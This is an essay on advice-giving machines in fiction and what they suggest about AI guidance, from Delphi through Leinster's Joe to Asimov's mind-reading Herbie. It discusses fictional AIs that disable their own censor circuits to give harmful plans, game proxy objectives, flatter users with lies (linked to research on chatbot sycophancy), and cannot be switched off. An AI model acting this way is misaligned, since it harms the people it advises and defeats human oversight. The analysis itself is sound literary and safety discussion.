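# Machines that give advice in fiction, and their influence on what people expect of AI guidance

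## What is an advice machine, and where did the idea come from?

An advice machine is a machine, fictional or real, that people ask for answers, recommendations or plans, and whose output they then act on. Satellite navigators are modest examples, as are chatbots built on large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) when people ask them how to treat a rash or handle a dispute with a landlord. Fiction has many grander ones, most of them from the 1940s onwards. These are computers the size of a building that store all recorded knowledge and take questions from governments or from anyone who walks in, and in the stories, consulting them often ends badly.

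An advice machine causes harm differently from a robot rebel, the more famous menace of science fiction. The literary historian H. Bruce Franklin lists many rebels in *Computers in Fiction* (2000). In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a metal brain builds a rampaging army of robots 300 feet tall, and in Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", a chess machine murders its inventor for beating it. These machines can do damage without human help, whereas an advice machine only produces words or figures, which have no effect until a person acts on them. This makes blame harder to place, since the person could have asked a better question, checked the answer or ignored it.

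### The four steps of a consultation

A consultation has four steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Framing: a person turns a want into a question. The question may leave out what matters most, or the person may stop at one question where two were needed.
2. Interpretation: the machine fixes what the words mean. It may fix on a sense that the words allow and the person never had in mind.
3. Answer: the machine delivers its output, which may be false, incomplete, slanted to please, or true and open to two readings.
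4. Action: the person does something on the strength of the answer. People misread good answers, follow bad ones, ignore sound ones, and sometimes lose the means of telling which is which.

This is only a way of sorting cases. Most of the interesting failures involve more than one step, and the parties tend to disagree about which step to blame.

A few terms recur in the scientific argument about such machines. In writing on AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world, while a genie carries out commands. In older use, an oracle is a divine source of answers, such as the god at Delphi. Literal-mindedness is doing or answering exactly what the words say, regardless of what the speaker meant. The stated goal is what someone told the machine to achieve, and the intended goal is what that person wanted from it.

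Suppose you ask for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. An oracle names a flight, while a genie buys the ticket. If the flight includes an overnight layover in Frankfurt, the machine has followed your request too literally. You asked for the lowest fare but wanted a cheap trip with most of the weekend in Lisbon.

The idea of a literal-minded servant is much older than computers. In *The computer in science fiction*, the novelist Michael Kurland retells the legend of the golem, a clay servant that Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague brought to life in the sixteenth century. The rabbi's wife asked it to fill two large water kegs in her kitchen. She forgot to tell it to stop when they were full, as any human servant would have known to do, so it kept fetching water. In Kurland's account, the golem had only one of the cabala's three kinds of intelligence, knowledge, and lacked wisdom and judgement.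 "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has the same flood, and "The Monkey's Paw" tells a crueller story of the same kind about granted wishes. The golem is a genie rather than an oracle, but a machine that answers questions can misinterpret words in the same way.

### Before computers

A story is good evidence of what its author could imagine and what an editor thought worth printing, but not of what readers believed. In 1879, for example, a New York newspaper ran a story about a diplomat with a clockwork brain, but that doesn't show that New Yorkers expected to meet one. Finding out what people believed requires surveys or records of what they did. Showing that a story changed their beliefs requires further evidence, ideally a comparison between people who encountered the story and similar people who did not. Hindsight also distorts the sample. Kurland credits science fiction with a few lucky guesses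 about computers but says it was often wrong, and the stories still read today probably include a disproportionate share of the lucky guesses.

With that caution, the history of the idea can start at Delphi. Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, wanted to know whether to attack the rising power of Persia. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, in *Selections, Part I*, he first tested the oracles in something like a controlled trial. He sent messengers to seven oracles, six Greek and one Libyan, with orders to wait until the hundredth day after leaving his capital and then ask what the king was doing. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, which he had chosen because nobody could guess it. The oracle at Delphi named the tortoise, the lamb and the bronze. Croesus was convinced, and gave thanks with 3,000 sacrificial beasts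 and 117 gold bricks. He also came to trust the oracle of Amphiaraos, though Herodotus could not discover what it had answered.

Croesus then asked both oracles whether he should march against the Persians, and they replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He assumed they meant the Persian one. He also asked whether his own reign would last. The priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. A Lydian named Sandanis told him more plainly that he had little to win and a great deal to lose, since the Persians wore leather, drank water and owned nothing worth taking. Croesus ignored him, marched, and destroyed his own empire.

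Croesus sent to Delphi to complain. In A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus, *Histories* (1920), the priestess replied that a prudent man would have sent again to ask which empire the god meant. She added that the mule was Cyrus, the Persian king, whose mother was a high-born Mede and whose father was a Persian of lower rank. Croesus accepted that the fault was his.

By the priestess's account, the answer was true, and Croesus acted wrongly on it because he never asked the follow-up question. But she is defending her own institution, and the answer could not have been wrong, because it fit victory and defeat equally well. Elsewhere in the same book, Herodotus is less forgiving and calls a similar oracle deceptive. Delphi had promised the Spartans that they would measure the plain of Tegea with a rope. They marched there carrying chains for their future slaves, lost the battle, and measured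 the plain as slaves themselves, wearing the chains they had brought.

A person can have excellent grounds for trusting a source and still misunderstand it, as Croesus did. His tortoise test was a good one, and it established that Delphi could know a hidden fact about the present. But he was ruined by an ambiguous sentence about the future, which the test did nothing to help him interpret.

Legend credits Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar and philosopher, with making a talking head out of brass. In Robert Greene's Elizabethan play about him, the head speaks while Bacon is asleep, but the servant on watch does not think its few words worth waking his master for, so nobody acts on them. By the nineteenth century, such heads were a stock subject for jokes. In Edward Page Mitchell's "The Tachypomp" (1874), reprinted in *Tales of Science* (2023), an eccentric tutor boasts of his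 half-built android by listing its predecessors, including Bacon's head and a metaphysical statue by Albertus Magnus that Thomas Aquinas smashed after losing his temper at its syllogisms.

In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), the narrator visits an academy where a professor and forty pupils work a frame twenty feet square. The professor claims that with it the most ignorant person can write on philosophy, politics, law or theology without talent or study. The frame holds all the words of the language on small pieces joined by wires. Cranks turn the pieces into new combinations, and scribes copy down any run of words that seems to make sense. Swift was mocking the scientific pretensions of his day, as Franklin observes. He was also mocking the customers, who treat the machine's random text as learning and value it above human thought. Of the four steps, the failure is in the answer.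 Nobody has framed a question and the machine interprets nothing, so any sense in the output comes from the scribes who choose it.

Swift's professor promises a great deal of text. The idea that a machine cannot make mistakes appears in the debate over a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770 and that toured Europe and the United States into the 1830s. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836, correctly, that it had a man inside, on the grounds that it sometimes lost and a pure machine would always win. Franklin takes this argument as a sign of a widespread belief that machines were infallible. One essay cannot show how widespread the belief was, but Poe was arguing in earnest about a real object, which makes him a somewhat better witness than a novelist.

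In Mitchell's *The Ablest Man In The World* (1879), a Swiss watchmaker named Rapperschwyll sets out to improve on the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. He builds a machine that takes in facts rather than figures and produces conclusions. He insists that these are always true, because the machine has none of the personal bias that spoils human reasoning. He replaces the brain of an eleven-year-old boy from a Moscow asylum with the mechanism, which sits under a silver dome that unscrews. Twenty years later the boy is Baron Savitch, a favourite of the Tsar with a fortune of some forty million rubles, and Rapperschwyll expects him to be master of the world within ten years. An American tourist gets Savitch drunk, unscrews the dome and drops the machinery into the Atlantic.

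Nobody in the story ever catches the machine in an error, though the only assurance that it never errs comes from Rapperschwyll, who made it. The failure is in the action, because he has put the machine in a body that can act on its conclusions, and no person judges them first. Savitch does advise people, and he is rumored to have unlimited influence over the Tsar, but the court doesn't know that his advice comes from a machine and so has no reason to ask how far to trust one.

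In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster explored the effects on the people who ask for advice more fully than any of these writers. In his imagined future, humanity lives underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the touch of a button. Each room contains one book, the Book of the Machine, published by a Central Committee. Anyone who is hot, cold, dyspeptic or at a loss for a word looks in the Book to find which button to press. The Book also covers morals. According to its entry on parents, their duties cease at the moment of their child's birth. Vashti, the main character, kisses her copy when she thinks no one can see. Later editions of the Book open with a printed prayer.

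In Forster's story, people serve the Machine more efficiently but less intelligently over the years. Each person knows his own duties better and his neighbour's worse, until nobody understands the whole Machine. Then small faults appear. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint but refuses to say whether anyone else has complained. The sighs continue, and she eventually hears them as part of the melody. People also get used to stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. When the beds stop arriving, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and a popular lecturer advises everyone to wait patiently for its recovery. At the end, Vashti is still kissing the Book and pressing buttons in the dark.

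The failure here is in the action, but it develops more slowly than Croesus's. He misread one sentence, while Forster's people no longer know enough to judge any sentence in the Book and have lost the habit of minding when the results are bad. Their only remaining check is to complain, and their complaints go back to the machinery they are complaining about.

### From mechanical men to installations

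Forster's Machine is as large as a civilisation, which was unusual for its time. According to Franklin, writers before the 1940s mostly gave their thinking machines a human shape, even when they knew better. Mitchell knew how big Babbage's engine was but still imagined a superior machine that fitted inside a skull. ENIAC, an electronic calculator funded by the US Army, was shown to the press in February 1946. It filled a large room, and newspapers wrote of "giant brains". Franklin finds that colossal machines were commonplace in the fiction that followed, and that some of them did the calculating for an entire society.

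Some writers in the 1950s based their future computers on real machines of the time, bulk included. Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) puts political power in a central computer named EPICAC XIV, a play on ENIAC and its commercial successor UNIVAC. The entry *Computers* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives a more comic example from a 1959 book by John Wyndham, in which people still feed in programs on packs of punched cards in 2044.

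Fiction had big computers before ENIAC, however. A. E. van Vogt's Games Machine, which the encyclopedia gives as an example of a computer the size of a building, began appearing in a magazine serial in August 1945, six months before the press saw ENIAC. Kurland quotes a 1944 magazine story with an adding machine more than five stories tall. Swift's frame already looked like a piece of furniture rather than a person. Franklin describes the images of the big computer and the mechanical man as running side by side through the 1940s and 1950s. Real computers most likely made the big computer, previously one option among several, the ordinary way to picture a thinking machine.

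The change of shape affects what can happen in a plot. Baron Savitch can go to a ball, hold a young woman's hand and negotiate a treaty. A machine the size of a building can do none of this, and unless the author connects it to weapons or factories, it can only reply. People have to come to it, put their question in a form it accepts, wait, and take the answer away, so framing, interpretation, answer and action become separate scenes, and a mistake can happen in any of them. There is also usually only one such machine for a whole country, so a bad answer reaches everyone who asks, whereas a bad answer from Savitch would have embarrassed the Tsar.

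## What goes wrong when a machine answers exactly the question it is asked?

In some of the best stories about advice machines, a machine that can only reply does harm with true answers. The answers are also clear, unlike the one Delphi gave Croesus. People get exactly what they asked for, yet they end up worse off or make somebody else worse off.

The problem differs from story to story. A person may want something harmful, and a correct answer helps him get it. He may want something decent but not know how to ask for it. Or whoever set the machine's task may have left out something important, which the machine then sacrifices to achieve the rest. A remedy for one of these problems may not work for another. A list of forbidden topics might stop a poisoner, but it would not help a biologist who wants to know what life is.

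### A correct answer to a harmful request

Murray Leinster published *A Logic Named Joe* in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* under his real name, Will F. Jenkins. The press had first seen ENIAC only that February, so he almost certainly wrote the story without having heard of it. The Computer History Museum thinks he had little first-hand knowledge of computing, though he may have read press reports about the work of people like the engineer Vannevar Bush.

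In the story, every household has a "logic", which looks like a television with keys instead of dials. It connects to the "tank", a large building that stores every known fact and recorded broadcast and is linked to other tanks across the country. Users type requests to get a programme, a video call, the weather, a share price or the winner of the day's race. Logics also keep accounts and give advice on chemistry, physics and love. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises the story mainly as a forecast of the desktop computer and the internet.

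The narrator repairs logics for a living, and one thing he knows they can't do is explain what your wife meant when she said "Oh, you think so, do you?" in a certain tone of voice. He blames women for this, but his example shows the machine's weakness. It handles words and facts well but doesn't understand what a speaker means by them.

The trouble starts when one logic, which the narrator later names Joe, leaves the assembly line with a flaw too small for any gauge to detect. The flaw makes it an individual. The company installs Joe in the Korlanovitch family's flat, and on Sunday the family goes out for a drive and leaves it switched on. Joe explores the tank, discovers that logics could do far more than anyone asks of them, and rearranges the tank's relays so that people will ask for more. At about two in the afternoon, logics begin to display an announcement that they now offer "directive"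 as well as "consultive" service, and that anyone who wants to do something and doesn't know how need only ask.

Consultive service gives people the facts they request, while directive service takes an aim and returns a plan. The logics have always had the facts for such plans, but their censor circuits used to answer improper questions with a notice that public policy forbade the service. Joe has blocked those circuits too.

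One of the narrator's colleagues asks a logic how he can get rid of his wife, just to see what happens. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette. When he answers that she is blonde, it tells him to colour her soup with green shoe polish, which contains a chemical fatal only to blonde women, and adds that no court will convict him. No human experiment had revealed this property of the chemical, but the narrator assumes at once that the claim is true, since a logic can't make mistakes.

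But the man in the workshop was joking, and even if he had been serious, he might have meant divorce. The logic asks a follow-up question, but only to get a fact that the plan requires. There was no harmful request until the machine took his words at face value, so the most memorable answer in the story is not quite a correct answer to one. The machine treats a bank president the same way when he jokingly asks how to rob his own bank.

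Most of the other customers mean what they type. A fourteen-year-old asks how to make a lot of money fast, gets the design for a counterfeiting device, and spends two thousand credits before the police catch him three days later. The police can tell his notes from real ones only because he couldn't resist tinkering with the printer. The town has fifty-four more robberies than usual in twenty-four hours. Another customer gets a new way to serve leftover soup. A drunk who wants to hide his condition from his wife learns that a certain shampoo neutralises alcohol, and he gets rich on the patent. A researcher asks how to make a vacuum tube that needs no heated filament, a problem his colleagues have worked on for thirty years, and gets the answer.

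Leinster's narrator says that Joe only wants to work properly, unlike the ambitious robots of other stories, which decide that humanity is inefficient and must go. An inspector would have found no hostility in Joe. A repairman could not have removed the murder recipes by fixing a separate fault, because they come from the same process as the soup recipes. The narrator thinks working out how to poison someone differs only in degree from working out a cube root.

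Joe, or at least its design, still shares the blame for the poisonings. Joe advertises its help to people who had no thought of committing a crime. It also wants so strongly to provide the service it thinks logics should provide that it treats the censors as an obstruction rather than a safeguard, and removes them. A librarian who did both would share the blame, even if she meant well.

Some of the damage happens without anyone intending harm. Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator who has had four husbands and an acquittal for homicide, asks how to find "Ducky", her old nickname for him. The records don't contain the answer, so Joe makes the logics ask people for their names and tries out a new "secretarial service" on them by displaying their debts, arrests and marital history. Anyone else who types the name will see the same details, so the whole town loses its privacy in the search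 for one man.

The narrator calls the tank and demands that the technicians shut it down. They can't, because it does the computing for every business office, distributes ninety-four per cent of broadcasts, carries all calls and holds the record of every business agreement. Without it, a technician tells him, people would return to a kind of civilisation they have forgotten how to run. The characters in Forster's *The Machine Stops* had also forgotten how, but their Machine was falling apart, while the tank is working better than it ever has.

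The technicians try to cut off the dangerous facts instead. They have blocked the data on high explosives and are working on anything that bears on murder. They are losing because Joe combines facts that look innocent separately, and a censor that checks one fact at a time will miss the combination. Nobody would think to restrict the composition of shoe polish, for example. The Computer History Museum reads the story as being about restricted information and who should be allowed to have it, which is fair but doesn't explain why the technicians are losing.

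Meanwhile, people with larger ambitions are consulting their logics. One man asks how to introduce his favourite social system at once, but not whether it would be any good. Some back-to-nature enthusiasts ask how to make humanity abandon its cities, and a gang of self-declared Superior Men asks about weapons. A retired preacher of seventy asks how to cure the human race of lust, and gets the design of a broadcasting station that would do it. He is caught only because he asks for donations to build it, not having thought to ask the logic how to raise the money. These requests are more frightening than the poisonings because one person who succeeded would impose their choice on everyone else.

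The narrator works out that only a logic could have set up such a pattern of relays. He goes to a coin-operated logic in a restaurant and asks whether a logic can be modified to help with long-term planning beyond the scope of human brains. It answers that this takes only a microscopic change, which has happened once, by accident. He asks how to get the altered logic, and the screen gives him the Korlanovitches' address. He drives there, tells the children that their logic, Joe, is about to break down, swaps it for a spare and takes it home to his cellar. He had been afraid that Joe would grow suspicious, but logics can't lie, and it was a proper question. A malicious machine, or one that preferred to stay switched on, would presumably have withheld the address.

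### A question the asker cannot frame

In Robert Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953), the characters want to understand the universe, and a machine named Answerer understands it completely. A vanished race built Answerer to serve less sophisticated races. No one in the story means any harm, and Answerer is eager to help, but it can respond only to valid questions.

The first visitor is Lek, who strides from star to star and can hold Answerer in his hand. Since the beginning of time, Lek and his kind have gathered a substance they call purple and piled it into a mound. He asks what this is for. Answerer knows, but the answer is part of a larger explanation that Lek hasn't asked about, so it replies that his question has no meaning. Eighteen creatures then ask why a nineteenth appears whenever eighteen of them gather, and how things can be in different places if there is no distance.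 Distance does exist, but not as they conceive it. Answerer hopefully asks them to rephrase the question, but they can't.

The last visitors are human. Lingman, an old biologist with a failing heart, asks what life is. Answerer tells him that he is referring to a fragment of something larger, and that the fragment makes no sense apart from the whole. When he asks what the larger thing is, Answerer says that question is invalid too. Morran, a young physicist, asks whether the universe is expanding, and learns that neither "universe" nor "expanding" applies. He tells Answerer to use its own terms, but it can only answer questions.

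Lingman sees the problem first. He tells Morran that he couldn't use the zodiac to explain why Morran was born under Scorpio, in conjunction with Saturn, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. The question has what logicians call a false presupposition, and any direct answer would endorse it. Answerer's refusals are therefore scrupulous rather than stupid, but they don't help the visitors. Lingman dies against a stone wall while Morran is still complaining.

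Sheckley's closing maxim, "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer," is false as a general rule. Croesus's messengers asked Delphi what their king was doing at that moment without knowing that he was boiling a tortoise. Leinster's electrical researchers could state precisely what they wanted after thirty years of failing to find it. In the game of twenty questions, a player who starts with no information about which item was chosen can pick it out from more than a million (2^20, or 1,048,576) if each yes-or-no question halves the possibilities.

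The player does start with something, however, because the game works only if the right item is among the possibilities he is considering. The truth about purple isn't among Lek's. Lek lacks categories that fit the world and some way of recognising an answer if he got one. So the maxim holds in a weaker form: to ask a useful question, you need to know roughly what kind of thing would count as an answer. The electrical researchers had that knowledge, and it may have taken them a good part of the thirty years to acquire it.

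The maxim also owes some of its force to Sheckley's rule that Answerer can't untangle a muddled question, a restriction by its builders that the machine itself regrets. A human astronomer would not only call the question about Scorpio invalid but also explain that the planets don't determine when people are born, and might say something about what does. Even under the builders' rule, the two men make a little progress. When Morran asks about death, Answerer calls it an anthropomorphism, meaning a human notion projected onto the world. Lingman then asks whether anthropomorphisms are unreal, and learns that they are partly false and partly true of a limited situation. He has already concluded by then that their basic assumptions are wrong, and he might have eliminated more of them with more time and a healthier heart.

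Morran compares himself and Answerer to a worm and a superman, and near the end Sheckley wonders how the visitors could understand the true answers. This is a separate and more serious problem. If the gap is that wide, neither a better question nor a more helpful machine would help, because the visitor might hear the whole truth and still not understand it.

Douglas Adams reversed the same difficulty by having the machine give an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* began as a BBC radio comedy in 1978, and Adams turned it into a novel the following year. In the fourth radio episode, summarised in the British Comedy Guide's *The Primary Phase, Episode 4*, hyperintelligent beings build a supercomputer named Deep Thought to settle the meaning of life. In the novel, two programmers ask it for the Answer. Deep Thought asks what they want the answer to, and they reply that they want the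 answer to life, the universe and everything. The computer says it can do this but will need seven and a half million years.

Two members of a philosophers' union burst in to complain that machines should stick to arithmetic. The computer, Deep Thought, calms them by pointing out that they could live well off the publicity as long as they keep disagreeing in public about what the answer will be. When the day comes, crowds fill the square outside and Deep Thought announces that the answer is forty-two. It says it has checked the result thoroughly and suggests the problem is that nobody has ever known what the question was.

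"Life, the universe and everything" names a topic without asking anything about it, so no answer, including forty-two, could be right or wrong. Answerer would have rejected the request immediately. Deep Thought asks the right follow-up question, but accepts the task even though the reply only names the topic. A refusal would have briefly disappointed two programmers. Instead, Deep Thought works for seven and a half million years and leaves its makers no better informed, although it does warn them just before giving the answer that they won't like it.

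The makers then ask for the Question. Deep Thought can't supply it, but it designs a greater computer that can. This computer is the Earth, which has living creatures among its components and takes ten million years to run its programme. A demolition fleet destroys it five minutes before it finishes. Two of the project's sponsors, who have been living on Earth as mice, have a chat-show contract waiting, so they decide to make up a question. They reject "What is six times seven?" as too literal for an audience and choose "How many roads must a man walk down?" because it sounds significant without committing them to any meaning. Sheckley's visitors at least knew they had failed, but people who can't frame their question also have trouble noticing when they have accepted something that only sounds like an answer.

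### An instruction with something missing

Stories in which an instruction leaves out a crucial detail were already a recognised type of computer plot by the early 1960s. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*, Marcia Ascher (1962) called one theme "Literal Fulfilment". In these stories, people have to be careful what they tell computers to do, because computers carry out instructions to the letter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants requests just as literally.

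Ascher didn't claim that her survey was complete. Six of the stories she lists had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself, and her bibliography includes neither Leinster's story nor Sheckley's. Her survey is good evidence that the theme was familiar to someone who worked with computers and read science fiction, but it isn't a reliable measure of how common the theme was.

In one of her examples, Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working on..." (1958), programmers leave a seemingly minor detail out of a system that routes and schedules an entire railway, and confusion follows. In another, Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952), people evacuate a city in wartime and leave the computer running. When they try to return three years later, the computer gets in their way. *Reviewing Miller, Part 3*, a review on the science fiction readers' site Worlds Without End, describes robot policemen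 arresting jaywalkers under laws everyone has forgotten, a jail serving prisoners empty trays until they starve, and bombers flying daily missions without bombs.

Those instructions presumably made sense when the city had food, bombs and an enemy. Nobody had told the system what they were meant to achieve, so it had no way to detect that they had stopped working. The golem of Prague made the same mistake with the water kegs.

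In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer chooses the American president by testing the candidates. In Ascher's view its criteria are admirable: honesty, intelligence and a desire for peace. Its internal workings are also safe from tampering. But the machine follows its instructions literally, and the men who know precisely how it works can fool it into choosing the man they have picked. The designers did ask for honesty, but the machine measures it by a test score, and a person who has studied the test can score well without being honest.

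In Edd Doerr's "Cybernetic Scheduler" (1958), a college uses a computer to register students and arrange their timetables. The college then has the computer advise students on which programmes suit them and work out which courses each member of staff is best suited to teach, and the result is chaos.

Ascher's conclusion covers more than the label "Literal Fulfilment" suggests. She argues that an erroneous instruction causes trouble, but that worse trouble comes when the people analysing a problem overlook or misunderstand part of it, which is especially likely when the problem involves human psychology and society. She says they should admit the limits of their own competence and of current knowledge. The rabbi's wife knew she wanted the golem to stop when the kegs were full and merely forgot to say so, whereas analysts who overlook part of a problem don't know what they have left out.

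She also doubted the reassurance that computers only gather information while people make the decisions. By the time the information reaches the person who decides, someone has already chosen which questions to ask and which facts are relevant, so the remaining decision is only a last, obvious step.

*The Golden Elephant* (Chen Qiufan, 2021) fits her description closely. The story opens *AI 2041*, Chen's collection with the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, and is paired with an analysis of the technology, according to Penguin Random House's contents list. In a note before the story, Lee writes that AI can pursue certain goals so single-mindedly that it does damage elsewhere. Because the story was designed to illustrate that point, it is unusually clear, but it can't count as independent evidence that real systems behave this way.

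Nayana, a schoolgirl in a future Mumbai, has a crush on a new classmate named Sahej. She pays a fortune-telling app two hundred rupees to tell her whether he likes her, but gets a refund because it has too little data. Then her mother signs the family up with Ganesh Insurance, which has a festival offer of half-price cover. In return for everyone's data, a set of apps with a golden elephant emblem sends each family member advice, and the premium rises or falls with their behaviour.

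Much of the advice is excellent. Nayana's grandparents take their medicine, her father gives up smoking and drives more carefully, and her eight-year-old brother eats fewer sweets because the rest of the family keeps them away from him. But whenever Nayana looks at Sahej's page or thinks about inviting him for coffee, the elephant interrupts with an absurd recommendation, or a page fails to load properly. The premium starts to rise. When she telephones him, the screen shows that it has gone up by 0.73 rupees, far less than the two hundred she had been ready to pay to ask an app what he thought of her.

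Sahej, whose family are Dalits, the people at the bottom of the old caste hierarchy who were once known as untouchables, explains what he thinks is happening. The system doesn't need the concept of caste, because its customers' histories contain the effects of caste whatever surname they use. Its designers gave it an objective function, which is a quantity that a system tries to make as large or as small as possible, and this system minimizes the premium. Past data associate a match between a higher-caste girl and a Dalit boy with a worse outcome, so the app discourages the match without taking Nayana's happiness into account.

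The explanation doesn't make clear what a teenage romance would cost the insurer. The app also warns her away from the slum district near Sahej's home, which makes sense because dirty water and disease lead to claims. Sahej mentions damage to the reputation of the girl's family, but Chen doesn't say how that would affect the premium. Nobody in the story examines the system, so the explanation remains the theory of a clever schoolboy who wants to be an AI engineer.

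If he is right, though, the same process produced the good advice and the bad, as in Leinster's story. A low premium is a reasonable proxy for the family's welfare when the app advises on smoking but a bad one when it advises on whom to love, and the notifications look alike in both cases. The story also differs from Leinster's in that Nayana never asked for a low premium. Her mother wanted cheap cover, and the company decided how to measure success. The app answers their question but presents the answer to Nayana as if it were advice about her own life.

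### What the stories offer as remedies

Leinster's censor circuits are the most direct remedy, and they seem to have worked well enough until Joe blocked them, which he could do because a logic could reach the switches. They also had to cover much more than murder. With the censors gone, wives ask how to tell whether their husbands are faithful, and find out, which suggests that the censors had been protecting unfaithful husbands as a matter of public policy. Someone always has to decide what to block. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1957), which Ascher also discusses, the designer of a military computer installs his own censor circuit, so that the computer cooperates on pure mathematics but answers every military problem with an insult. He imposes his conscience on everyone who uses the machine, though readers may approve. People quarrel over the requests that present-day chatbots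 refuse for the same reason.

Censorship would not help Lek, Lingman or Nayana, because nobody would forbid their questions. They need to ask better questions, or the machines that answer them need better instructions.

The best questioner in any of these stories is Leinster's repairman. Driving around in a panic, he considers asking a logic how to get out of his mess, but decides against it because it would only give him a foolproof way to murder Laurine. He is the only user who thinks about what kind of answer he will get before he types. When he does ask, he has already worked out that a logic must be responsible and needs little more than its address. Sheckley's maxim fits this scene better than it fits anything in his own story. Part of the repairman's skill is deception, since he hides his purpose by calling Joe's work highly necessary.

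Anyone can learn to ask careful questions, so better questions are a limited safeguard. In Leinster's story, humanity keeps its sex drive because the preacher forgot to ask about funding. If he had been as careful as the repairman, the broadcasting station would have been built before anyone knew about it. Teaching people to ask good questions helps poisoners as much as it helps people who mean well but can't express what they want.

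Fuller instructions would work for Baker's railway, where someone can find the missing detail and add it. They would also help Miller's city, if anyone had thought to tell it when to stop. Nayana's problem is harder because, according to Sahej, the insurance system already doesn't use caste, so forbidding it to do so wouldn't help. The company would have to notice that the system was producing unacceptable outcomes, for example by steering girls away from Dalit boys, and then specify which outcomes to rule out. Ascher's advice to admit what you don't know is sound, but it doesn't tell the programmer which instructions to write.

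No machine in these stories asks what an answer is for. The logics ask about hair colour and names, Answerer asks its visitors to rephrase, and Deep Thought comes closest before it accepts "Life, the Universe and Everything" as the question. Asking about purpose would have revealed that the man in the workshop was joking about getting rid of his wife, and might have given Lingman somewhere to start. It wouldn't have stopped a determined murderer, who could lie. But it would have taken little effort, and it is odd that writers who took such care over the follow-up questions never tried it.

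The remaining remedy is to switch the machine off. Ascher quotes a 1961 local newspaper editorial that reassured readers worried about machines taking over that "one can always pull out the plug." Leinster's technician had explained fifteen years earlier why one sometimes can't. Switching off works in the story because a single logic is causing the trouble and the town can do without it. Mr Korlanovitch even stops the trouble by accident when he turns Joe off on Sunday evening, and all the offers of directive service vanish until his children turn Joe on again the next morning. Nayana's solution is milder. Ignoring her app's advice costs only a few rupees, and her mother tells her that some risks are worth taking, even at a higher premium, so she leaves the app running and walks towards Sahej's neighbourhood while the phone vibrates with warnings.

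Switching the machine off also requires somebody who keeps wanting it off. The repairman can't hand Joe in, because the company might reuse the faulty part, so he pays for it and leaves it in the cellar. He sometimes thinks of taking an axe to it, but he hasn't done so by the end of the story. He also thinks about the couple of million dollars Joe could easily make him. And when he is old and bored with fishing, he could plug Joe in just long enough to ask how an old man can stop being old. He thinks that answer couldn't go to everyone, since the young need room.

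## What if the machine flatters, conceals or has aims of its own?

Leinster's repairman could trust the address he was given because logics can't lie. Without that rule, careful questions protect people much less. Even when a person asks the right question and the machine understands what he means, the answer can be false, or it can be true but serve somebody else's purposes. The person then needs a way to check the answer without using the machine.

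### An answer chosen to please

Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", a 1941 magazine story reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2021 at a company that makes robots. A new robot nicknamed Herbie can read minds because something went wrong in one of the 75,234 operations needed to assemble its brain. The only people who know are Alfred Lanning, the elderly director; Peter Bogert, a mathematician who wants Lanning's job; Milton Ashe, a young officer of the firm; and Susan Calvin, who studies the psychology of robots.

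Calvin is thirty-eight and secretly in love with Ashe. Herbie reads this in her mind, since she thinks of it all the time, and tells her that Ashe loves her too. At first she objects that Ashe has never given any sign, and Herbie asks whether she has ever given him a chance. When she asks about a pretty blonde who visited Ashe at the plant six months earlier, Herbie says the woman is Ashe's first cousin. Calvin had sometimes pretended to herself that this was so, and Herbie could have taken the idea from that daydream, but the match convinces her that everything else he said must be true.

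Bogert brings Herbie some calculations. Herbie finds no mistake in them and says Bogert is the better mathematician. Bogert then asks, with some embarrassment, whether Lanning is thinking of resigning. Herbie says that Lanning has already resigned, that the resignation will take effect once they have solved the mystery of the mind reading, and that Bogert will be the next director.

Lanning has meanwhile tested Herbie himself and found him to be a mathematical genius. Herbie agrees with Lanning that Bogert's reasoning is wrong, so he has now told both rivals that they are right. They discover the contradiction when they quarrel over the calculations, but neither suspects the robot. Bogert insists that Herbie can barely manage calculus. When Lanning threatens to suspend him, Bogert retorts that he knows about the resignation.

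Calvin finds out the same day, when Ashe shows her a sketch of a house he wants to buy and tells her that he is marrying the blonde. She runs to Herbie, who assures her that she is dreaming and that Ashe will love her when she wakes up. This lie is much worse than the first and gives him away. Lanning and Bogert then arrive and demand to know whether Lanning has resigned. Any answer would hurt one of them, so Herbie goes silent.

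Calvin explains the silence by the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The law doesn't define harm. An ordinary robot would know little about hurt feelings, but Herbie sees them directly and has to prevent them, so he tells people what they hope to hear. A rule meant to make robots safe therefore gives him a reason to lie. Researchers have measured a similar tendency in chatbots to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, which they call sycophancy.

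Herbie applies the rule badly even by his own standards. He counts the immediate pain of a true answer but ignores the greater pain when the lie is discovered. He could have foreseen that this would happen soon, since he could read Ashe's wedding plans in Ashe's mind.

Herbie's flattery also keeps the company from getting the answer it most wants. He knows what went wrong on the assembly line, but he has told Lanning that he doesn't, because it would wound Lanning and Bogert to have a machine solve their problem. Calvin uses this to destroy him. She keeps repeating that he must tell them the solution because withholding it hurts them, and that he mustn't because telling them hurts them too, until he screams and collapses. He never speaks again. The argument works only on a robot that can't settle for the smaller of two harms, as most human advisers would have done by telling Bogert the solution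 and accepting that he would resent it.

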